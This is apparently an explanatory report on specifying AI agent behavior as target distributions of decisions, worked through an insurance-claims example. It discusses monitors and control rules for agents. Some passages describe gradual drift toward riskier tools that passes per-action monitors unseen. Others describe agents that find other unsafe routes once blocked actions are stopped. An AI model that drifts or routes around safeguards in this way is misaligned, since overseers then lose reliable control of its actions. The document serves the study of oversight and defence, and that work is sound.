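# Specifying an AI agent's behavior as an expected distribution of decisions

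## What it means to specify behavior by a distribution

An AI agent is a program that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as paying invoices, changing code or settling insurance claims. Whoever deploys an agent needs a specification, which is a statement of what the agent should do, definite enough that someone can check its conduct against it. An insurer could write the specification as a rule, such as "deny any claim without a receipt", or as a distribution of decisions over many claims, such as "approve about 75% of claims". A single approval without a receipt breaks the rule, but no single decision can break the percentage target, because it applies only to a large batch of claims. An auditor who reads one file therefore learns almost nothing about whether the agent meets the target.

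Specifications for agents usually take the form of rules. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of how people specify and check the behavior of such agents. They ask whether a plan, meaning a finite sequence of actions, satisfies a safety property written in formal logic, typically one such as requiring authentication before access to data. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for companies that run agents, uses "behavior contracts" that list the conditions under which an agent may act and the limits it must respect. A grader marks each run as pass, fail or indeterminate. It combines ordinary code, which checks, for instance, that a cited document exists and that the figures add up, with a language model that scores the run against a rubric. Both approaches judge one plan or run at a time.

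People specify behavior by a distribution mainly because they cannot write the rules. An experienced claims examiner notices that a repair estimate is high for a car of that age, or that the account of the accident changed between two phone calls, and decides accordingly. Few examiners could write criteria that reproduce their own decisions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says that clear rules are predictable and make violations easy to spot, but fail to anticipate every situation. It says that judgment adapts to new situations but is harder to predict and evaluate. A target for the overall pattern of decisions seems to recover some of that predictability and ease of evaluation, because the insurer can leave individual decisions to the examiner's judgment and check the results in bulk.

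A requirement can be hard to turn into a rule that a machine can check, even after someone has put it into words. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language had the right meaning. This is only one benchmark, and newer models may well do better, but translation is the easier half of the problem because someone has already stated the requirement. Records of decisions, by contrast, are plentiful. An insurer that has never written down what its examiners know has probably kept every decision they made for years, and it can easily count the approvals.

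### Cases, policies and distributions

A *case*, written x, is one situation that the agent must decide, together with the facts available about it. The *case mix* P(x) is the share of each case among all the cases that arrive. The agent's *policy* π(a | x) is the probability that it makes decision a in case x. This has to be a probability because language models generate text by sampling, so an agent may approve a claim on Monday and deny an identical one on Tuesday. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, measure this probability by running the same prompt many times, each in a fresh session with no memory of the others, and counting the answers.

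The case mix and the policy together fix the overall distribution of decisions:

q(a) = Σₓ P(x) π(a | x)

To calculate q for a decision a, we multiply how often each case arrives by the probability that the agent takes decision a in it, then add up the products. Only that probability depends on the agent's policy. If the approval rate changes, the agent's policy may have changed or different claims may have come in, and we can't tell which from q alone.

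A *target distribution* is the share of each decision that the agent should produce over many cases. An *overall target* sets these shares for all cases together, such as "approve about 75% of claims". A *conditional target* sets them separately for each kind of case, such as one approval rate for stolen phones and another for water damage.

The target shares are often estimated from a *baseline*, which is either data or a reference system. The insurer might use its examiners' decisions from the past two years, or the agent's own early conduct. In *Agent Drift*, a simulation study of agents that work over long periods, Rath (2026) used the first 20 interactions of each workflow as the baseline for everything that followed. A baseline only records past behavior, so it becomes a target only when a person decides that the behavior was good enough to repeat.

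Comparing an agent with its target requires a *divergence*, a number that measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. The simplest is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in share for each possible decision. If the target is 75% approvals and 25% denials and the agent produces 70% and 30%, the total variation is 0.05. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence uses ratios of probabilities instead of differences. It grows very large when an agent regularly does something that the reference distribution almost never does, even if the gap in percentage points is small, and its value depends on which distribution is used as the reference. The *tolerance* is the largest divergence the specifier accepts. The word "about" in "approve about 75% of claims" indicates a tolerance without giving its size. A tolerance of 0.02 in total variation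 would allow any approval rate from 73% to 77%.

In these terms, a rule is a special case of a target. Garcia-Lorite and Merino point out that the benchmark for an agent can be a measured baseline, an expected distribution set from outside, or a distribution that puts all its probability on one outcome. "Deny any claim without a receipt" is a benchmark of the third kind, a conditional target of 100% denials for claims without receipts, with a tolerance of zero. In practice, rules and distributions therefore differ in how finely the specifier divides the cases and how much deviation the tolerance allows. Garcia-Lorite and Merino also caution that a divergence measures the size of a change but not whether the change is for the better. If an insurer's approval rate drops by five points, its agent may have become too harsh, or it may have started to catch a fraud the examiners missed.

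### An insurer with 10,000 claims a month

Suppose an agent decides 10,000 insurance claims a month. Of these, 80% are simple (such as a stolen phone with a police report) and 20% are complex (such as water damage with a disputed cause). Suppose also that competent examiners with every relevant fact and plenty of time would approve 85% of the simple claims and 35% of the complex ones, and that we treat these as the right approval rates.

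| Kind of claim | Claims per month | Right approval rate | Approvals | Denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 8,000 | 85% | 6,800 | 1,200 |
| Complex | 2,000 | 35% | 700 | 1,300 |
| All | 10,000 | 75% | 7,500 | 2,500 |

The same result follows from the formula for q:

q(approve) = 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.68 + 0.07 = 0.75

The overall target is then 75%, and the conditional target is the pair 85% and 35%. The pair contains more information, because a reader can compute the 75% from the pair and the case mix but cannot recover the pair from the 75%.

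An approval rate of 85% for simple claims is an average of the policy over thousands of different claims. It does not mean that the agent should approve each one with a probability of 0.85. An agent that always gives the same file the same answer would approve 85% of simple claims if 85% of them deserve approval. An agent that approved claims at random with that probability would arrive at the same rate. Real insurers have no table of correct rates, so the example assumes the figures to allow an agent's results to be compared with a known correct answer.

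### Three uses of a distribution

The 75% figure can be used in three different ways to control an agent, and the harm from a wrong figure depends on the use.

In the most ambitious use, the distribution defines right behavior, and the agent is judged only by how closely its decisions match it. Much of imitation learning, in which an agent learns a task by copying an expert, has this form. Ghasemipour and Zemel (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, described the main methods in the field as different ways of minimizing a divergence between the learner and the expert. For simulated tasks where a robot arm pushes things, they also wrote by hand a distribution over states, which specifies how often each physical situation should occur, and trained agents to match it. The agents learned a range of behaviors without any demonstration and without a reward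 function, which usually scores how well a learning agent is doing. This is a nearly pure form of specification by distribution, though pushing things with a robot arm is very different from insurance. The choice of distribution also matters. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of methods for learning from an expert whose actions the learner cannot see, warns that an imitator can visit states as often as the expert does and still not behave like the expert.

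Others have applied the idea to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) defines alignment as a "distributional property of action selection under uncertainty" and proposes to estimate it by simulating many outcomes of an agent's policy, including rare, very bad ones. In its stress tests, systems that predicted equally well behaved very differently in those rare outcomes. Developers who want a model's answers on contested questions to match the spread of opinion in a population also define the right answer as a distribution.

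A distribution can also constrain an agent that pursues something else. The insurer might reward its agent for high customer ratings while requiring it to stay close to a *base policy*, a policy the insurer already trusts, such as the habits of its experienced examiners. The distribution has to meet a much lower standard here, because the examiners need not have been right in every case. Conduct close to theirs only has to be unlikely to be disastrous, and the agent may look for improvements within that range. KL divergence is a suitable measure of closeness because it heavily penalizes any action that the base policy would hardly ever take. However, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows that when the base policy is only a learned imitation of a trusted one, an agent can stay close to the imitation without staying close to the original.

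The most modest use of an expected distribution is as an alarm. Someone compares the agent's decisions with the distribution and investigates when they diverge. The agent need not know that a target exists. This comparison is useful because checking actions one at a time cannot reveal a shift in their overall pattern. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, point out that current permission systems for agents evaluate each action without regard to earlier ones, so an agent can remain fully authorized while its behavior changes.

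If the approval rate falls from 75% to 68% one month, the three uses call for different responses. If 75% defines right behavior, the agent is wrong by seven points and has to approve more claims. If the distribution is a constraint, the fall is acceptable as long as it stays within the tolerance, whatever the agent's reason. If the distribution is an alarm, someone reviews the files and may conclude that the agent decided every claim correctly. A wrong target therefore leads to wrong decisions about people's claims in the first case, whereas in the last it wastes an investigator's time or lets a real problem go unnoticed.

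The alarm is also the use that has gone furthest in practice. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, recommends monitoring agents with "rules or behavioural baselines" that trigger alerts or pauses. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, similarly advises customers in *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* to record two to four weeks of an agent's behavior, including how often it uses each tool and how often it hands a case to a human, and to flag later departures from that record.

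De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, developed a version for banks at the Santander AI Lab. Their monitor compares the decisions a group of agents makes with an expected distribution and scores the match from 0 to 1, where 1 means the two distributions are identical. The expected distribution comes from a reference model that is calibrated to the deployment and stays fixed while the monitor runs. In a simulation with eight kinds of action, one of them forbidden, the agents first changed their mix of permitted actions and only later took the forbidden one. The monitor raised the alarm a median of 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 for a detector that tracked only the forbidden action. The researchers had designed the drift to begin in the permitted actions, which their monitor measures, and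 they claim only that such a monitor can warn earlier when drift takes this course. They present the system as a research proposal, not as something Santander runs, and concede that it "may miss harms that preserve the chosen marginals", meaning harms that don't change the monitored shares.

Their score also shows how much the choice of tolerance matters. If the agent's approval rate fell from 75% to 70%, the insurer would deny 500 more customers a month, but the score would fall only from 1 to about 0.998.

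### What the method depends on

Four questions decide whether a target distribution can do these jobs.

One question is where the target comes from. The example takes the right rates as given. A real insurer must work them out from its records, the opinions of its staff and perhaps the practice of its competitors, and it needs good reason to hold an agent to the result.

Past decisions may also be biased. If examiners spent years denying claims from certain neighborhoods too readily, a target rate computed from their records includes those denials. An agent that meets the target could repeat the old pattern, though it is unclear how closely.

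The right figure can also change over time, because storms, new products and new kinds of fraud alter which claims arrive and which deserve payment. Someone has to notice when the figure is out of date and decide what replaces it.

The insurer's target applies to 10,000 claims as a group, but each customer has only one. An agent can approve 7,500 claims in a month without approving the right ones.

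## What a distribution can require that rules cannot, and the reverse

A target distribution can constrain an agent loosely or tightly, depending on what it counts. The weakest form is an overall target, which counts decisions without separating them by type of case. In the insurance example, an agent can meet the overall target of 75% by approving 85% of simple claims and 35% of complex ones, or by approving 75% of each. A conditional target of 85% for simple claims and 35% for complex ones rules out the second approach.

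A target can also fix the average of a *feature*, which is any number computed from a case and what the agent did with it. If the feature is 1 for an approval and 0 for a denial, its average is the approval rate, so an overall target is one kind of feature average. A conditional target can also be expressed this way, using a feature that is 1 only for approved complex claims and should average 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.07. Other features aren't based on shares of decisions, such as the payout or the number of times the agent asks a customer for documents.

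Simple counts ignore order. An insurer may want its agent to ask for missing documents before it denies a claim, but an agent that denies first and asks afterwards produces the same counts. The strongest form of target is therefore a distribution over whole sequences of actions, from opening the file to closing it. This determines every count and average, but nobody could estimate it in full. With ten possible actions and eight steps per claim, there are 100 million possible sequences. In practice, a specifier sets targets for a few features of the sequences, some of which can depend on order, such as the share of denials that follow a request for documents.

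Givchi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Distributionally-Constrained Policy Optimization via Unbalanced Optimal Transport*, showed that two policies can choose each action equally often overall and still behave quite differently. Their agent moved up, down, left or right on a small grid with a reward on one square and a penalty on the square next to it. With a penalty of 10, the best policy was cautious, and they recorded how often it used each move. Then they cut the penalty to 1 and computed the best policy that used the moves in the same proportions. The new policy used them in different places. When they instead required the agent to visit each square as often as the cautious policy did, they got the cautious policy back.

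Another test required the agent to make some downward moves, which its best policy never used. The agent made them in the bottom right corner of the grid, where moving down mostly means bumping into the wall. An optimizing agent with an overall target is equally free to choose where it makes the required decisions, and it will make them where they reduce its reward least.

### Why an average belongs to a set of runs

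A target for the average of any feature over many runs describes the whole set of runs rather than any single run. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) worked out this distinction for computer security in *Hyperproperties*. They model a system as the set of all its possible runs. A *trace property* is a set of acceptable runs, and a system has the property if all its runs are in the set. "The system may not write to the network after reading from a file" is a trace property, because each run can be checked on its own. A *hyperproperty* is a set of acceptable systems, so checking it may require looking at many runs together.

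One of their examples is response time. "The mean response time in each run is less than one second" is a trace property, because a run with many requests has its own mean. "The mean response time over all runs is less than one second" is a hyperproperty. Suppose one run averages 3 seconds and every other run averages 0.5, with the same number of requests in each. With nine fast runs, the overall mean is 0.75 seconds and the system passes. With only one fast run, the mean is 1.75 seconds and the system fails. The slow run is the same in both systems, so we can't tell from that run whether the system meets the requirement.

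Whether an approval rate is a trace property therefore depends on what counts as a run. It is a property of many runs if the insurer's agent handles each claim in a separate session. But if the insurer treats a month's work as one run of 10,000 decisions, "approve between 73% and 77% of claims each month" becomes a trace property that an auditor can check against the monthly log.

The distinction also matters when engineers change a system. Clarkson and Schneider point out that removing some of a system's permitted behaviors can break a hyperproperty but never a trace property, because all the remaining runs were acceptable before. They imagine a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If a programmer restricts the program to always output the secret bit, it still does only what it was already allowed to do, but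 it now reveals the secret. Similarly, an insurer might stop its agent from approving small claims immediately. The change breaks no rule about single claims, but it could push the approval rate below 73%, so the insurer has to measure the rate again.

In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to agents built on language models. They describe a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. If the assistant offers different times depending on whether a busy hour is a confidential interview or an ordinary meeting, it leaks the reason, even though the user is free at every time it offers. They prove that a monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will detect none of these leaks. For agents that act partly at random, they show that a safe agent and a leaky one can both produce the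 same run, so seeing that run, like seeing a single approved claim, doesn't tell an observer which agent is at work.

The researchers also tested nine language models as monitors. The models approved nearly all of the actions when shown them one at a time, but flagged the problem when shown the two runs side by side. None of the six commonly used guardrails the researchers surveyed compares runs.

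### Requirements for each output and for all outputs together

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) puts both kinds of requirement on a language model into a single formula. It starts from a trained model and defines features, each of which is 1 if a text has some property and 0 if it doesn't. The specifier sets each feature's expectation, which is its average over everything the model writes. In the paper's example, a feature that marks texts about sports has an expectation of 1.0. Every text must then be about sports, because any 0 would bring the average below 1. Another feature marks texts that mention a female character and has an expectation of 0.5, so half of all texts must mention one, but any particular text may or may not.

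Many models would satisfy both constraints, including a useless one that alternates between two fixed sentences about sports, one of which mentions a woman. Khalifa and colleagues therefore add that, of all the distributions that satisfy the constraints, the new model should have the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original. If any distribution satisfies the constraints, exactly one meets this further condition. When the constraints concern averages, as with the female characters, it usually has the form

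p(x) ∝ a(x) exp(λ · φ(x))

Here φ(x) is the list of features, λ contains one weight for each feature, and ∝ means we still have to rescale the results to add up to 1. If a constraint has an expectation of 1.0, its weight goes to infinity, which deletes every text that violates the constraint and rescales the rest.

The researchers applied this to a model that wrote short biographies, 7.4% of them about women, and set a target of 50%. The formula multiplies the probability of every biography of a woman by the same factor, exp(λ). To make the two groups equal, that factor must be 0.926 / 0.074, or about 12.5, so λ is about 2.53. After rescaling, each biography of a woman is 6.8 times as likely as before and every other biography is 0.54 times as likely. The relative probabilities within each group stay the same, so the model should write about women more often without changing how it writes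 about them.

Kruszewski, Rozen and Dymetman (2023) extended averages of this kind to models that respond to an input, such as an agent deciding a claim, in *disco*, a software toolkit for these methods. The weight λ is the same for every input, and the average over all inputs has to hit the target. Suppose the insurer's base policy approves 80% of simple claims and 20% of complex ones, or 68% overall, and the insurer wants 75%. The formula then multiplies the odds of approval by about 1.61 in every case. If the insurer instead sets conditional targets of 85% for simple claims and 35% for complex ones, each kind of claim gets its own weight, and the odds rise by a factor of 1.42 for simple claims and 2.15 for complex ones.

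| Kind of claim | Base policy | Adjusted to an overall target of 75% | Adjusted to a conditional target of 85% and 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 80% | 86.6% | 85% |
| Complex | 20% | 28.7% | 35% |
| All | 68% | 75% | 75% |

The agent's approval rate was 15 points too low for complex claims and only 5 points too low for simple ones, but the agent can't learn this from the overall target. The smallest change that reaches 75% therefore leaves it too generous with simple claims and too strict with complex ones.

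The formula defines the desired model exactly, but no one can draw text from it directly, so Khalifa and colleagues trained a model to approximate it. The share of biographies about women rose from 7.4% to about 36%, well short of the 50% target. In four further tests, they required every biography to be about one profession and half of them to be about women. The trained models kept to sports in 92.9% of biographies but to science in only 74.7%, and women made up between 29% and 38% of the biographies. These were small models by current standards, and newer training methods may come closer. Still, a developer who writes "100%" into a training objective can't assume the resulting model will reach it.

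The same experiments show that a rule about single outputs cannot require variety across them. In one test, every text had to be very positive in tone. A competing training method, which looked for the highest-scoring text, produced a model that wrote "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" in all 10,000 samples. Each copy satisfied the rule, so the defect is visible only when someone compares the samples.

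### What a monitor of single actions misses

Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, argues that this blindness affects agent monitors in general. When a company approves an agent for use, it accepts a certain profile of behavior, which Fernandez represents as a set of acceptable action sequences. A monitor then checks each of the agent's actions against fixed rules and reports any violation. Fernandez claims that nobody can tell from these reports whether the agent still fits the profile the company accepted. Suppose two sequences both follow the rules, but only one fits the profile. The monitor reports "no violation" for both, so any conclusion drawn from its reports must be the same for both, and therefore wrong for one of them.

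Fernandez illustrated this with a simulated agent that used two safe tools, two "boundary" tools that write data or send messages, and two risky tools. After 50 steps, the simulation gradually shifted the agent's choices toward the boundary tools. Between the first 50 steps and the last 50 of a 300-step run, safe tools fell from 72% of actions to 26% and boundary tools rose from 20% to 70%. The monitor reported no violations, and it couldn't have reported any, because its rules prohibited two tools that the agent didn't have and limited delegation chains to a depth of ten, when the agent never went beyond one. The simulation illustrates the problem but gives no evidence of how often it occurs. Fernandez repeated it in a real agent framework, but with a scripted stand-in for the language model.

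His remedy is to store the mix of tools the agent used in its first 50 steps and keep comparing its tool use with that mix. In the simulation, a score based partly on this comparison crossed its alarm threshold at step 256, about 200 steps after the drift began. A detector that compared the agent with its own history reacted strongly at first, but its score fell from 0.388 to 0.270 as the drifted behavior became part of that history.

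Fernandez's proof has a gap because it assumes only that the profile includes some sequences and excludes others. If the profile consists of every sequence without a forbidden action, a monitor that flags forbidden actions identifies it perfectly. To avoid this problem, he takes a sequence outside the profile, replaces its forbidden actions with safe ones, and asserts that the result is still outside. But suppose the profile requires at least 70% safe actions and no forbidden ones. A sequence of six safe actions, three boundary actions and one forbidden action doesn't fit the profile. Replacing the forbidden action with a safe one makes seven of the ten actions safe, so the new sequence fits.

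The theorem becomes true if we also assume that the profile contains some condition on whole sequences, such as a mix of tools, that an agent can fail while following every rule. The conclusion then follows almost immediately, because a monitor that doesn't measure the mix of tools can't detect a change in it. The result still matters because many companies rely on monitors of this kind.

Fernandez also assumes that monitors judge each action without regard to earlier ones, and writes that every practical mechanism he knows of works this way. But some familiar rules do use memory. A rate limit, for example, counts previous actions before it allows another. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) propose policies that depend on everything an agent has done so far in a task, so an agent could be allowed to send external email, but not after it has read confidential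 data. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's sequence of tool calls against formulas in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events. In Fernandez's simulation, a rule that blocked boundary tools whenever they made up more than half of the last 50 actions would have stopped the drift.

Rules and distributions therefore overlap more than Fernandez's theorem suggests, if a rule can use a running count. But enforcing a percentage one action at a time can be unfair. If an insurer blocked every approval after the 7,700th in a month, the next customer with a valid claim would be refused because of how earlier claims had turned out. The count also has to cover all of the agent's sessions. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which develops spending limits for agents, notes that a monitor judges only the run it observes,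 so an insurer that opens a new session for each claim would have to keep the count outside those sessions.

### Why a tolerance does not mean never

Unlike a distribution with this kind of tolerance, a rule can exclude an action completely. Suppose the insurer's agent can also delete claim files, which it should never do. The target is 75% approvals, 25% denials and 0% deletions, with a tolerance of 0.02 in total variation. An agent that approves 74%, denies 24% and deletes 2% is within the tolerance, even though it deletes 200 files a month. A tolerance of 0.001 would still allow ten deletions a month.

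KL divergence can be stricter. Measured from the agent's distribution to the target, it becomes infinite if the agent ever does something to which the target assigns zero probability. It stays finite when measured in the other direction, as does Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant that Fernandez uses and that never exceeds 1. But the strict version is reliable only if the target's zeros mark forbidden actions. If the insurer estimates the target from two years of records, a zero for, say, reporting a claimant to the police may mean that examiners must never do it, or only that they had no occasion to.

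The formula from Khalifa and colleagues leads to the same conclusion, because a finite weight multiplies a probability by a positive number, which can make an output very rare but not impossible.

Many specifications for agents limit the probability of a violation. Dantas and colleagues include a probabilistic version of temporal logic among the languages for safety properties. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing agents, requires the output to be acceptable with at least a given probability, whereas the usual software test requires one correct output. It allows a verdict of inconclusive as well as pass and fail, because a few runs may not be enough to decide.

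If the insurer handles 10,000 claims a month, a limit of "violated with probability below 0.01" per claim still allows almost 100 violations a month on average. To have a 99% chance of a month without any, the insurer would need a probability of about one in a million per claim, assuming violations are independent.

The most detailed version of this approach is the (p, δ, k) contract, which Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, set out in full. It divides an agent's constraints into hard and soft ones and makes two demands on each session:

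- With probability at least p, the agent violates no hard constraint at any step.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft constraints that the agent satisfies falls below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

With ten soft constraints, such as citing the relevant policy clause, and with p at 0.99, δ at 0.1 and k at 3, the agent may break one soft constraint at any time. If it breaks two at once, it must recover within three steps in 99% of sessions. Allowing for recovery makes sense for a system that acts partly at random, because a single lapse in tone or format does little harm if the agent corrects it.

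The hard constraints are more troubling because they mark violations as serious without ruling them out. Bhardwaj and colleagues write that a single hard violation breaches the contract, but under their definition an agent satisfies the contract as long as such breaches occur in no more than 1% of sessions. If a hard constraint prohibits disclosing another customer's medical records, the agent could disclose them in 100 of 10,000 sessions and still conform.

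Having a second agent review the first can make violations much rarer, but only if the two agents rarely fail on the same cases. If each fails 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one case in 10,000. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested whether failures were independent, using 18,000 tasks that one agent handed to another. When both agents ran on the same model, they failed together on 90% of the tasks on which at least one of them failed. At that rate, two agents that each fail 1% of the time would fail together about 0.95% of the time, so the review would prevent very few violations. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap significantly.

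### Combining hard limits with a target

A hard limit has to come from something other than the agent's own tendencies. Kaptein and colleagues compare two common ways to control agents. An instruction in the prompt, such as "never send customer data without approval", makes violations less likely but cannot prevent them. Removing the agent's permission to send email makes sending impossible, but also blocks all legitimate emails. In this report's terms, the prompt shifts the distribution and the missing permission is a hard limit.

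Mathematically, hard limits and targets combine easily. We write b(x) = 1 for every permitted output and b(x) = 0 for every forbidden one, and the formula becomes

p(x) ∝ a(x) b(x) exp(λ · φ(x))

The factor b(x) removes the forbidden outputs, and the weights then adjust whatever is left until the averages are right.

That adjustment can make the agent approve claims regardless of merit. Suppose the insurer forbids its agent to approve any claim without a receipt, and 10% of claims lack one. To reach 75% overall, the agent has to approve 83.3% of the others. If the share without receipts rises to 30%, the agent can approve at most 70% of all claims, and no policy satisfies both requirements. The specifier should decide in advance which requirement to relax. If the receipt rule allows no exceptions, the agent has to miss the target, and the insurer should treat the miss as a sign that the target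 no longer suits the claims coming in.

A rule is no longer a hard limit if it is combined with a distribution in a single score, because an agent could make up for breaking the rule by matching the distribution more closely. Bhardwaj and colleagues also define a drift score that gives a weight of 0.6 to violated constraints and 0.4 to the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the agent's actions and a reference distribution. With twenty equally weighted constraints, breaking one adds 0.03 to the score, which a decrease of 0.075 in the divergence would cancel. The score may work as a general warning, but hard violations need a separate verdict, which their framework also provides. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, each contract lists a class of acceptable outcomes, and the limits can go into a separate document, the "operating envelope", which several contracts share and the company can update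 on its own schedule. A run passes only if it satisfies both the contract and the envelope.

Enforcing a limit after the model has produced an output works better than training alone, but it can mean discarding most outputs. In a simple test, Kruszewski and colleagues wanted every text from a small language model to contain the word "amazing". Training brought the share to 57%. Adding a filter that discarded unsuitable samples raised it to 100%, but the filter kept only about one sample in ten. For an agent that acts in the world, such a filter has to run before the action takes effect, because no one can discard a payment that has gone out.

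Blocking actions doesn't guarantee a good result either. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents carrying out transactions for customers, in which a safety system blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is only one study, but the problem is general, because a hard limit stops only the actions its author thought to forbid.

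## Where the target distribution comes from

A target distribution is useful only if someone has good reason to trust it. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of unsolved problems in the theory of AI agents, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) discuss quantilizers, agents that pick at random among the better actions of a "trusted" distribution. They find the idea appealing, but they ask where trusted distributions come from and leave the question open.

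Suppose we score actions with an imperfect measure of what we want. A distribution is "trusted" if the measure's average error, over actions drawn from it, stays below some bound c. Individual actions may still be terrible, provided they are rare enough to keep the average error low. Anyone who vouches for a distribution is therefore vouching for the error bound as well as the share of each decision. An insurer's files show that its examiners approved 75% of claims, but not how many of those approvals were mistakes. To find that out, someone has to decide a sample of the claims again.

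### From what people did to what an agent should do

With 240,000 decisions from two years of records, the insurer can estimate its examiners' approval rate to within about 0.2 percentage points, but it doesn't follow that an agent should approve the same share. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) states that any argument establishing that something ought to be done must have at least one premise about what ought to be done. For example, the frequency claim "Few people tell the truth" does not by itself imply that lying is ethical.

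More data on people's choices doesn't show why they made them, because different reasons can leave the same record. Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, points out that a person who chooses option A over option B may be acting on a deep conviction or a whim, following the crowd, or misunderstanding the options.

Kim and colleagues accept that adding a premise such as "machines ought to have our values" would make the argument valid, but they think the premise is false. Most people cheat a little, and a machine that copied them would cheat too. People also don't want to have all the values they observe in others. Few designers would build a machine that is only as honest as the average person if they could build one that is always honest, apart from the exceptions moral philosophers generally allow.

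Their example of a robotic wheelchair shows how easily the extra premise goes unnoticed. The wheelchair learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians, and it behaved well. If it had learned on a crowded New York street, it would have learned to jostle. The data showed good behavior to copy only because the researchers had picked well-behaved pedestrians, and that choice was a judgment about how people ought to walk.

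Courts have dealt with the same problem in negligence cases, where defendants often argue that they did what everyone else in their trade does. Moffett and Moore, in *The Standard of Care*, trace the answer to a 1903 opinion in which Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "what usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done", but that reasonable prudence sets the standard. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand held a tugboat's owner liable for two barges lost in a storm because the tug had no radio to receive weather warnings. Most tugs had none either, but Hand reasoned that a whole trade can lag behind. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many US courts follow, took a similar view of medicine in 2024. According to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, customary practice informs the institute's new standard for doctors but does not determine it.

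If a frequency is evidence of what an agent should do, the strength of that evidence depends on who produced the frequency and under what conditions. An insurer can get a target distribution from at least five sources, and using each one requires a different assumption.

### Records and expert panels

Records of human decisions are the easiest source to use, because the insurer only has to count the decisions. This assumes that the examiners knew what they needed to know and were trying to do what the insurer now wants from the agent, so that their mistakes were rare or canceled out. Mistakes that cancel out don't distort an overall target. If examiners wrongly denied 500 of 10,000 claims and wrongly approved another 500, the approval rate is still correct, even though one decision in ten was wrong.

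Records of outcomes usually omit the reasons for them. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares language models with the decision policies of different organizations. It found that in one domain, models with very different decision processes reached similar accuracy. An approval rate likewise doesn't show whether examiners approved claims because the claims were valid or because denials took longer to write up.

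The insurer could instead ask a panel of its best examiners to decide a sample of claims again, with every available fact and no time pressure. This is close to how the insurance example defines the right approval rates, but it is expensive. With 400 claims and an approval rate near 75%, the margin of error is about four percentage points, twice the tolerance of 0.02 used earlier. The panel would have to decide about 1,800 claims to reduce it to two points. The insurer therefore has to choose between a precise estimate of what ordinary examiners did and a rough estimate of what its best examiners would do.

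A panel also has to deal with disagreement. DARPA, the US military's research agency, built its In the Moment program around cases in which experts disagree, mainly in battlefield triage (deciding which casualties to treat first). When announcing the program, DARPA (2022) noted that two seasoned leaders in the same situation may make different decisions, often with no single right answer. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, describes the goal as a score for how closely an algorithm's decisions match those of a trusted human. The program measures trust by whether people are willing to hand difficult decisions to the algorithm.

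The researchers don't simply count decisions. They describe each expert by a few attributes and then set the AI to match. For one triage dataset, *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), researchers chose the attributes from earlier literature and interviews with triage experts, and wrote scenarios in which each answer indicates a high or low level of an attribute such as risk aversion. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, used four attributes:

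- how much a patient's responsibility for the situation counts against them
- how far the medic favors patients from their own unit
- how much weight the medic gives to their own safety
- whether the medic searches for more casualties or stays with the current ones

They assessed 64 military medical staff on these attributes, showed them decisions by AI systems whose attributes matched theirs to varying degrees, and asked how much they trusted each system. Trust correlated only weakly with the closeness of the match (0.22 and 0.23). When participants had to choose between a matched system and an unadjusted one, they delegated to the matched system 85% of the time.

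Pooling experts' decisions can produce behavior that none of them would choose, and matching a single expert avoids this. Suppose six of ten medics would always search for more casualties and four would always stay. An agent with a pooled target of 60% searching would search at some incidents and stay at others for no medical reason. But an agent that matches one expert also inherits that expert's preferences. A medic who puts their own unit first may well trust an AI that does the same, and the medic's trust gives patients from other units no reason to accept the AI.

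Using an expert panel therefore assumes that its members' judgment should govern the decision, even where other competent people disagree. Training and experience support this assumption for medical facts, but less so for values. Kim and colleagues cite research in which even professional ethicists' intuitions differed little from those of ordinary people.

### A population's spread of opinion

If no group of experts has special authority, a designer can ask everyone. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call a model *distributionally pluralistic* if it is as likely to give each answer as the population it represents. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write this as

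P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

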